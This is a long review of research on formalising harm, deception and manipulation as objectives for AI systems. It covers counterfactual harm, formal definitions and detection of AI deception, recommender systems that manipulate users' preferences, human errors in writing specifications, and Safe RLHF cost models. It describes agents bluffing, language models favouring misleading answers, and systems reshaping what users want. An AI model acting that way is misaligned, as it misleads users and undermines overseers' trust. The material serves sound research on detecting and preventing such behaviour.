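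Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and could make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes this trade, whatever weight it puts on variance, and if that weight is high enough, it cancels her investment. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces her expected return, because losses that the market would have caused anyway don't count as harm.

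### Why a penalty on outcomes can fail

The engineer could try to avoid counterfactuals by subtracting an extra 0.5 for every death after treatment 2. Treatment 2 would then score 0.7, and the system would choose treatment 1. But suppose a new strain of the disease reverses the two treatments, so that treatment 1 now cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the system still chooses treatment 1, which now kills patients who would have lived untreated (10% of everyone treated). Retraining on new data doesn't help, because the outcome statistics haven't changed.

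Richens and colleagues proved that any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome can select a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has less expected harm and at least as much expected utility. The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that the user cares enough about outcomes that the best result of any of these actions beats the worst result of any other. It also applies to reward models and cost models trained on human judgments, if they score only what happened.

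The theorem gives no probability for such a change. The harm penalty also still works after the change only because Richens and colleagues assume the system has an accurate causal model of the new situation. An engineer who knew that much about the new strain could move the 0.5 penalty to treatment 1. The theorem rules out a fixed set of penalties that works in every environment.

### Preemption, tips and the choice of default

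A comparison with the default can give the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone there. The refugees would have died anyway, so the formula above gives zero harm, but most people would say the drone harmed them.

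Beckers and colleagues instead look for the actual cause. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of utility, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, we imagine the alternative while holding some other facts as they were. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the drone struck first. If we remove the bombs but still assume that the rebels kill no one, the refugees live, so the bombing counts as harming them.

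A default level of utility also helps distinguish harming someone from failing to help them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. This approach also covers the harm when a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. The formula from Richens and colleagues gives no harm in this case if following the guidelines is the default action, because the doctor took that action.

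The answer still depends on choices that people may dispute. Suppose a self-driving car has too little time to alert its driver, Bob, before it hits a stationary car. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. If the causal model contains only the collision and the fence as options, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and he is right that he could then have steered clear, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength, since it shows exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree. But someone has to settle such disagreements before training.

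For cases like the drone's, Richens and colleagues extend their formula to follow only selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that the extension gives no principle for selecting those paths. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes classes harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Researchers therefore have several exact definitions of harm but have not agreed on one.

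### What trial data can reveal about harm

Suppose researchers run a very large randomised trial of treatment 2 and find that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. They can't tell which treated patients would have lived without treatment, because nobody is both treated and untreated. The expected harm is 0 if all the treated patients who died would have died anyway, and 0.2 if all of them would have lived without treatment. A trial of treatment 1 would produce the same two survival rates and therefore the same range.

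Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. Counterfactual harm usually isn't identifiable from a trial. The exact figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how the treatments work. A real doctor would have to learn how they work from other evidence, such as post-mortems or knowledge of the drug's chemistry.

Richens and colleagues also calculated harm for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to trial data. The dose that most improved average symptoms was 19.3 mg a day, and a λ of 100 lowered it to 17.3 mg. They found that a dose below 19.3 mg could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials couldn't test directly.

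Harm is even harder to measure when it has to be separated by cause. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, separate the harm a drug does directly from the harm it does through side effects. In one of their examples, the direct effect makes half the patients worse and the side effect restores them, while the other half are made worse by the side effect and restored by the direct effect. Nobody is worse off overall, yet each effect harms 50% of patients. Even a randomised trial gives only upper and lower bounds for these percentages, though information about patients, such as age and heart rate, can narrow the bounds.

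In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) show which counterfactual objectives can be used to compare policies from data. They assume that, among people with the same recorded features, past decisions were as good as random and every option had some chance of being chosen. The data are then enough to rank all policies if and only if the objective is additive, meaning that the part of the score that depends on the decision is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. The average of each term can be estimated using only the outcomes of people who received that option.

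"First, do no harm" fails this test if it means that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. Applying that preference requires knowing how many patients would live if untreated *and* die if treated, which can't be calculated by adding separate averages. Koch and Imai also proved that when there are only two options, every additive objective ranks policies the same way as some ordinary objective over actual outcomes. So for a choice between treating and not treating, a counterfactual objective is either impossible to estimate in general or unnecessary.

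With three options, additive objectives can express something new. Suppose a judge can release a defendant, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. An additive objective can penalise the judge for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. It can't add a special penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on two outcomes for the same person, one if released and one if supervised.

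An AI system might have learned its own causal model, but *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that observers can only estimate from the system's behaviour how much harm it expects a decision to cause.

### The case for using averages

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe an alternative they call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients with the same known features do worse on average with it than without it. A trial can measure this directly. The insulin experiments used a constraint of this kind, which allowed the new settings to make some days worse as long as other days made up for them.

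Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a penalty on counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. Suppose an improved version of treatment 2 cures 82% of patients and kills 18%. Its expected harm is 0.09, so with λ = 1 it scores 0.73, which is lower than treatment 1's score. Choosing treatment 1 instead leads to two more deaths per hundred patients. Some patients might accept a higher risk of death to avoid being killed by their own treatment, but nobody could check afterwards how many people the policy had spared from counterfactual harm.

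Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, gave an example in which averages seem to miss a danger. In a trial, a treatment lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points. Combining the trial with records of men who chose for themselves shows that the treatment would kill 21% of all the men, who would otherwise live. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud show that averages reveal the same danger if we group the men by what they would have chosen. The treatment raises the death rate by 70 points among those who would have declined it and lowers it by 70 points among the others. They also prove that, given the same data, harm is detectable with averages exactly when it is detectable with counterfactuals. A doctor can also act on the averages by asking patients what they would choose. The two approaches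 can still give harm different weight.

Giving harm extra weight can favour the more dangerous option. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil consider a choice between a 1-in-6 and a 1-in-7 chance of being shot. Everyone would prefer 1 in 7. Suppose each person has a fixed fate in each game, and the two fates are independent. Of every 42 people who switch to the safer game, on average six live who would have died and five die who would have lived. If a rule weights each death caused by switching more than 1.2 times as heavily as each life saved, it will therefore favour the 1-in-6 game.

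One remedy they discuss is to compare each person's chances instead of fixed fates, so that the 1-in-7 game is better for everyone. If treatment 2 raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%, nobody's chances get worse, and the harm could disappear. How much harm the treatment does would then depend on whether a patient's fate without it was already settled, which the trial can't show.

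*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes another problem in a hypothetical example about tuberculosis. It ranks the outcomes, from worst to best, as death, extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent disease |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant disease, 1/2 recover with side effects |
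| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant disease, 1/6 recover without side effects |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches treatments whenever the change helps at least as many patients as it harms could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm more patients than they help compared with no treatment.

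The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients do worse and ignores how much worse. Richens and colleagues' penalty avoids it because a system with that penalty leaves the default only if expected utility rises. Average utility avoids the circle too, but someone has to put a number on each outcome, and Sawant and Stensrud show that any order of the three treatments can result from reasonable-looking numbers. Preferences about counterfactuals are not irrational in themselves. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that they can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, provided an "outcome" includes what would have happened under every option.

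### Deception requires a belief and an intention

Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and test it in two small games. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the statement, and it is false, and
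3. S does not believe the statement.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy, meaning that it would be willing to choose some other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

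In one game, S is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak S. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. S's best policy is always to defend, and T's best response is to attack only if S retreats.

When a weak S defends, T acts as though S were strong. T would have attacked had it known S was weak, so T has a false belief. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and collect all 3 points, so S defends to prevent an attack. S doesn't believe it is strong. All three conditions hold, so the definition correctly classes the bluff as deception. It also correctly excludes honest mistakes, which fail the third condition.

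The definition does less well with false beliefs that S did nothing to create. Suppose a shopkeeper persuades a customer to buy a coat by truthfully describing how warm it is. The customer wrongly assumes the coat is wool and wouldn't buy it otherwise, and the shopkeeper knows it isn't wool. All three conditions hold even if the shopkeeper has no idea what the customer assumes. Many people would call this deception only if the shopkeeper had encouraged the mistake or at least noticed it.

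Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to train S not to deceive. Path-specific objectives remove the influence of S's action on T's decision during training, so S has nothing to gain from bluffing. Shielding checks each new policy against the definition and rejects it if it deceives T in any situation. Both methods produced an honest policy in the game above. In the other game, S can score only by giving T hints about a hidden number, and one time in ten a false hint scores higher. Path-specific objectives left S with nothing to learn in this game, because they remove honest influence along with deception. Shielding produced honest hints, but it requires a safe policy to start from, and the researchers could check every situation only because the games were tiny and T's policy was fixed.

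### Whether a language model believes what it writes

In those games, the researchers set the payoffs and knew how each agent would respond to any observation. Nobody has such a description of a chatbot and its user. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict the model's behaviour. This view is hard to apply when the model may be playing a character, because its answers may then fit the character's beliefs rather than its own.

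*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an example of output that looks deceptive but has no intention behind it. A program flips one coin to decide whether to write that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to write that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will trade and won't admit it. But the second flip doesn't depend on the first, so the program isn't hiding anything in order to gain from it.

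Language models also choose words partly at random, so a model can give a false answer even when it assigned the true one a higher probability. A model's later report also may not reveal what it believed earlier. Suppose someone asks a model to choose a secret number, reply only "DONE", and reveal the number later. If the only randomness is in the final answer, repeated runs can give different numbers even though everything before that answer was identical, so the model can't have settled on a different number in each run beforehand.

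To test for deception, Shkolnikov looks at which answer the model favours before one is chosen at random, and whether that preference depends on what there is to gain from misleading someone. If a model falsely denies trades that happened but doesn't falsely admit to trades that didn't, its errors are the ones that benefit it. In experiments on two families of models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the supposed mechanism. But other experiments gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect whether a model favours a misleading answer. Researchers can therefore test for parts of the definition, at least when they control the situation and can see the model's probabilities.

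Other definitions of deception don't require intent. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title bases its formal definition on signalling between animals. These definitions suit someone who mainly wants to prevent users from being misled, since a false belief can do as much damage when it is unintended. They still require evidence of what users came to believe and why.

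*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This definition avoids ascribing intentions to the model, but it can miss deception that arose in training without any designer wanting it.

### Manipulation has no agreed definition

Carroll and colleagues identify four aspects of manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023).

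| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person increase the system's reward in training? |
| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective? |
| Covertness | Is the influence hidden from the person? |
| Harm | Does the influence harm the person? |

For example, a recommender system rewarded for engagement may have an incentive to make people's tastes more predictable, because predictable people are easier to keep watching. The incentive alone doesn't show that the system has learned to do this. Showing that would require knowing how people's tastes would have developed without the recommendations, which is another counterfactual.

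The four aspects help an engineer ask the right questions, but they don't set how much of each amounts to manipulation. Covertness is especially hard to apply. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts it as a useful proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. For instance, a companion chatbot might beg a lonely user not to log off, and the user may see exactly what is happening and still give in.

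*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore focuses on the process. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and treats deception as a special case. This definition covers the begging chatbot, but applying it requires judging how the user reached a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead someone to a belief they authentically endorse. To write this distinction as a formula, an engineer would need a measure of authentic endorsement.

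Shifts in belief are easier to measure than manipulation itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective, and uses belief shift to test whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics can counter their effect. This works in an experiment where the researchers have given the chatbot its hidden objective. But a training constraint that limits belief shift would also penalise a chatbot for talking someone out of a dangerous misconception.

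### When the system changes what people want

Even a perfect measure of influence would not settle whether the person is better off, because influence can change the preferences they use to judge that. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues model this as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, transition probabilities and one reward function. The dynamic version has a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences (elsewhere, θ stands for the trained system). The system's actions can change θ, and the same event can have different rewards under different values of θ.

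Suppose someone rates an evening outdoors at 8 and an evening of videos at 3. After ten evenings of videos, their tastes change, and they rate an evening outdoors at 2 and videos at 10. The objective could use any of several ratings:

- By the original ratings, the app should never have changed the person's tastes.
- By the new ratings, it should have changed them as early as possible.
- By the ratings at the time, the ten evenings cost 5 points each and every later evening gains 2, so changing the person's tastes pays off after 35 evenings.

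Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings. Under the third rule, this can happen without anyone intending it, because a system that maximises people's satisfaction at the time can succeed by making them easier to satisfy.

Always using the original ratings would prevent that, but it would also count against a music course that bores a student for ten weeks and leaves them with a lifelong love of opera. Requiring an action to be an improvement by both sets of ratings would also block the course, because it is worse by the student's original ratings. Each of these rules can be written exactly in mathematics, but somebody still has to decide whether the student's ratings from before or after the course should take priority.

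## Whether people can write and check a formal specification

Once a doctor has decided what the pump must not do, somebody has to turn the decision into a formula, and the doctor should be able to check the result. Advocates often say that people can read logical formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on anyone besides the papers' own authors.

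### Checking a logical formula

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods well (the use of logic to specify and verify computer systems). The test used a game of capture the flag on a small grid, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any stationary red robots. Each participant judged 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic (LTL) that adds time limits and numerical thresholds, as in "z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491". Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer yes, no because some of these plans lose, or no because no plan can meet the specification.

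Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have averaged about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan, although a specification is valid only if every plan it allows wins.

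Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Participants liked specifications written as indented English text best, but neither that format nor decision trees measurably improved their accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. The task was new to everyone, so people with practice in checking specifications might do better.

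Trained people also make mistakes in simpler exercises. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their research after a speaker at a robot planning talk made an error while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested 158 students from three years of a university logic course and 29 researchers who had met LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and most also judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. They made errors in all three exercises, most often when translating English into LTL, which is what someone writing a specification has to do.

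One question concerned a panel of coloured lights and the formula "Red". Without an operator in front, the formula applies only to the first moment, so a panel whose red light is off at first and then stays on violates it. A reader who reads an "eventually" into the formula will wrongly think the panel satisfies it. Participants in these studies sometimes overlooked an "always" or "eventually", or added one by accident. If an engineer left the G out of the pump's formula G (low → X alarm), the formula would require an alarm only if the first reading was low.

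People do much better when they only have to match a specification to a behaviour. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave 15 people without AI expertise a table of rewards and three videos, and asked which video showed the behaviour the rewards would produce. They chose correctly 91% of the time. The tasks were very simple, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and involved no chance. The question was also easier, because participants had to find one behaviour that fitted rather than rule out every possible failure.

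### Understanding a fairness rule

Job applicants and defendants rarely choose the formula used to make decisions about them, but they may want to object to it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether members of the US public understand fairness rules well enough to do so. In the first of two online surveys, 147 people read a plain-language description of demographic parity as a rule for a decision such as hiring, then answered nine questions. One question was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants, which it does not.

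The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Seven of the questions were true/false or yes/no, so guessing would have earned about 4. People who said they had applied only the given rule averaged 7.1, while those who had used their own ideas of the right decision averaged 4.9. Some of the low scorers may therefore have been judging what they considered fair instead of what the rule required.

In the second survey, 349 people each saw one of four rules, this time with pictures. The hardest rule required equal false negative rates, meaning that qualified men and qualified women must miss out on offers equally often. People with more education understood the rules better.

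Participants who understood a rule poorly tended to view it less negatively, so lay people who don't object to a fairness constraint may simply not have understood it. The capture-the-flag players were also too ready to approve specifications. Asking people whether a specification looks acceptable is therefore a weak check.

### Writing a reward function

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to write a reward function for a simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

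The participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct answer gave 1 point whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from this. Yet 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for something else, usually to guide the learner. In the end, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to express the task, because in some layouts the policy with the highest total reward performed the task badly.

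One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry −0.35, and being both −1. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The agent earns about 2.7 points on the way there and about 10 while eating until it gets thirsty, then loses about 9 on the way back. That is less than 4 points in 28 steps, compared with about 8 for staying at the water.

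Like this participant, 83% of the group chose rewards by judging how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned that the rewards add up over time, although the algorithm maximises the total. Participants also tended to fit their rewards to the particular algorithm they were using. Twenty-two of them tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded an earlier function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

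Professional researchers add guidance to their reward functions too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). In 13 of them, the reward function included guidance on how to drive as well as measures of the outcome. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some kinds of guidance provably leave the best policies unchanged, but the engineer has to design them separately from the true reward.

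Writing is also harder than reading for people without training. In another part of their study, Rani and colleagues showed 15 people videos of a robot and asked them to write a specification that would produce the same behaviour. Only 47% of the reward tables were correct, and only 18% of the goals, which listed the facts that should be true at the end. A common mistake was to include a temporary fact, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", when the robot had put it down by then. In a follow-up with five people, the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, and 67% of the reward tables and 73% of the goals were correct. A better interface may therefore help a lot, at least in tasks this small.

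### Asking a language model to write the formula

The user could instead describe the behaviour in ordinary language and have a language model write the reward function in code. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how much a good description helps in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*.

The researchers used three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two target reward functions, which stood for what a user might want. The language model Gemini 3 had to write a reward function without seeing the target. The researchers compared how Gemini's function and the target ranked 500 simulated runs. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

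A language model that had read the target's code wrote the most detailed descriptions. For the first pandemic target, its description included how to weigh outcomes against each other. For example, having another 1% of the population critically ill was as bad as the strictest level of lockdown. Gemini's reward function scored −0.14 with this description and −0.08 without one. For the first insulin target, the detailed description raised the score only from 0.16 to 0.21.

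Descriptions worked much better for some simpler targets. The score for the second insulin target, which was based on treatment costs and avoiding death, rose from −0.20 to 0.84. The score for the second driving target, which was just the average speed of all vehicles, rose from 0.67 to a perfect 1.00. Each score is an average of only three attempts, and for some scores the attempts varied widely.

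The researchers' own method has two stages and never runs the simulator while designing the reward.

1. **Choose what to measure.** One copy of the language model plays the user and another plays a facilitator. They list objectives people might have, drop those that the system can't measure, and write a short program to measure each of the others. For the pandemic, these might be the share of people critically ill and the strictness of the rules. The model also guesses the range that each total could take over a whole run.
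2. **Compare imagined outcomes.** The algorithm invents outcomes by picking random totals within those ranges. It pairs outcomes that differ in at most two measures, such as fewer critical cases under a long lockdown and more cases under looser rules. It asks for a judgment on the pair about which the reward functions that still fit the earlier answers disagree most. From all the answers, it calculates a weight for each measure, and the weighted sum is the reward function.

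Gemini had the same detailed description in both columns of the table, and used it either to write the reward function directly or to judge pairs of imagined outcomes.

| Task and target | Writing the formula | Comparing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic 1: illness, strictness, stability, no needless tightening | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic 2: illness, strictness, stability | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin 1: health risks and insulin use | 0.21 | 0.84 |
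| Insulin 2: treatment costs and death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Driving 1: speed, safe distances, smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Driving 2: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Comparisons helped most with the first insulin target and made little difference to driving. When the description was less detailed, like one a careful user might write, comparisons lowered the score on the first driving target from 0.27 to −0.03. They probably helped elsewhere partly because each comparison covers the totals for a whole run, so whoever makes it doesn't have to work out how small rewards will add up. The trained participants in the food-and-water game made mistakes in working that out.

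Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also simulated a user by using the target function itself, with some random errors, to decide 2,000 comparisons. The scores were 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic and 0.74 and 0.71 for insulin. These may be somewhat too high, because the researchers fitted the simulated user to the same 500 runs they used for scoring. No people took part in any of the comparisons. The researchers leave open whether users can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

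### Letting people judge the behaviour

A language model may also fail because the type of reward function it has to write can't express the request. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rescue robot that should deliver all supplies of one kind before starting on another. An ordinary reward function can't express this if the current state doesn't show what the robot delivered last. When the researchers asked a language model to write one anyway, it often referred to variables that didn't exist.

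The method has the model write two reward functions. One scores the choice of the next subtask and can take the previous subtask into account, and the other scores individual movements within a subtask. Thirty people without special expertise watched videos of the trained agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. When the instruction was to deliver one kind of supply at a time, agents trained with the two-level reward averaged 4.76, while those trained with an ordinary reward averaged 2.42.

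In a cooking game, the request was to chop the ingredients in a particular order, and the ratings were 4.47 and 1.70. An ordinary reward function can express this order, but only one of the model's attempts did, because the code had to infer from coordinates what the agent was chopping. A type of formula that matches how people describe tasks can therefore help even when it isn't necessary.

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to describe. A four-legged robot told to trot forward can earn a high reward for speed by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. Anyone watching would see that this isn't a trot, but the training statistics may not show it. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a model that processes video. Language models write a reward function, the robot trains on it in simulation, and the video model describes how the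 movement differs from the request. The language models then use a record of all their attempts to choose an earlier one to revise.

On three unusual gaits, the full method was accurate 51% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 11% without the record of earlier attempts, and to 2% without either the record or the video feedback. The researchers didn't test the method with the record but no video feedback, so the separate contribution of the video feedback is uncertain. Excluding ties, human raters preferred the method's results to those of rival methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, so for at least one gait they had almost no preference.

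Judging behaviour by watching it can also mislead. A panel of video models rated one rival method's trot 3.94 out of 5 on average, but the trot scored 0% on a measure that combined staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness.

### Which part of the work suits the user

Writing the formula is the task users are least suited to. Even people with training often get it wrong, and a user who can't write a formula is unlikely to spot an error by reading one. An engineer or a language model should write the formula, and the user should judge the behaviour it produces.

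Users can often recognise a bad outcome when they see it. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people a specification with examples of the behaviour it allows, and asking them to choose among several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one. The examples need to include failures. In a small grid, a program could search for plans that satisfy the formula but still lose, and the user would only have to say that losing is unacceptable.

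Comparing outcomes is a good way to test a formula without any algebra. One check that Knox and colleagues propose is to take two outcomes, where people agree which is better, and see whether the reward function ranks them the same way. A doctor would prefer a day with 200 minutes at 90 mg/dL to a day with 15 minutes at 50, but the low-glucose formula from the insulin experiments ranks them the other way round. Building a whole reward function from comparisons is much more work. At ten seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take more than five hours.

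The user also has to set the tolerance, because how much harm is acceptable is a question of values. None of these studies tested how well people do this. Doctors already work with such limits, for example on the time a patient spends with low glucose, but a number inside a reward function is harder to judge until someone translates it into consequences. Another check from Knox and colleagues does this by calculating the level of risk at which two choices have the same expected reward. Suppose a car gets 10 points for completing a trip, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving then has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11. Almost any user could reject that crash rate, though few could say whether −100 is the right penalty. For the limit to be one crash in a million trips, the penalty would have to be about 10 million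 points.

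## Examples and written rules in place of a formula

Nobody has a formula for "harmful answer" that works for everything people ask a chatbot. Language model developers therefore collect human judgments, or write rules in ordinary language, and use a second model to turn these into a numerical score for training.

### Comparing two answers

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person who picks the better of two answers has to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers to the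 same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harm judgments train a cost model, which gives each answer a harmfulness score C. Both use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a human choice:

P(people judge A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the cost model to make these probabilities fit the crowdworkers' choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Training therefore also uses the safe and unsafe marks to set the zero point, pushing the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

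Dai and colleagues wanted to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every possible answer, so they limited the expected cost instead, requiring E[C] + d ≤ 0, where d is a margin the engineer chooses. During training, the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ as the average cost changes, so the engineer doesn't have to guess λ in advance. Human evaluators found that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, gave more helpful and less harmful answers after three rounds of this training.

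A limit on the average is much weaker than a limit on every answer. With d = 0, a model passes if nine answers score −1 and one scores +5, because the average is −0.4. Later researchers have tightened the requirement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds the Seldonian safety test, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

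### What disagreement does to the score

The cost also depends on how far the raters agree. If many people mark the same answer and the model fits only those marks, the best-fitting cost is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share who mark it unsafe. A crude insult that 95% of raters mark unsafe has a cost of 2.9. Advice about mixing two medicines might be deadly, but if only the 30% of raters with some medical knowledge notice, its cost is −0.8. The constraint then treats the advice as safe, and its negative cost offsets part of the cost of the insults.

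Comparisons have the same weakness. If raters split evenly over which of two answers is worse, the answers get equal scores, whether nobody can tell them apart or two communities hold firm and opposite views. A user from either community might say that the score doesn't measure harm at all.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to training on comparisons for another reason. When both answers are harmless, one must still get the higher cost, which can push a safe answer above zero. They point out that five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety marks, so the comparisons can outweigh the marks. The formula allows a model to put all the safe answers below zero and still keep them in order, but a real model fits its data imperfectly and may not do so.

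Pandit and colleagues also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. A novelist who asked how a character could pick a lock was told that it can't be done without a lockpick and to call a locksmith. The cost model scored this answer 0.80, which is unsafe, and gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, classed both answers as safe. They designed a rival method and chose these examples themselves, but the examples show that a cost model can penalise a refusal for naming what it refuses to do.

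### Adding up a rubric

A rubric is a list of written criteria with a weight for each. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual reward formula:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

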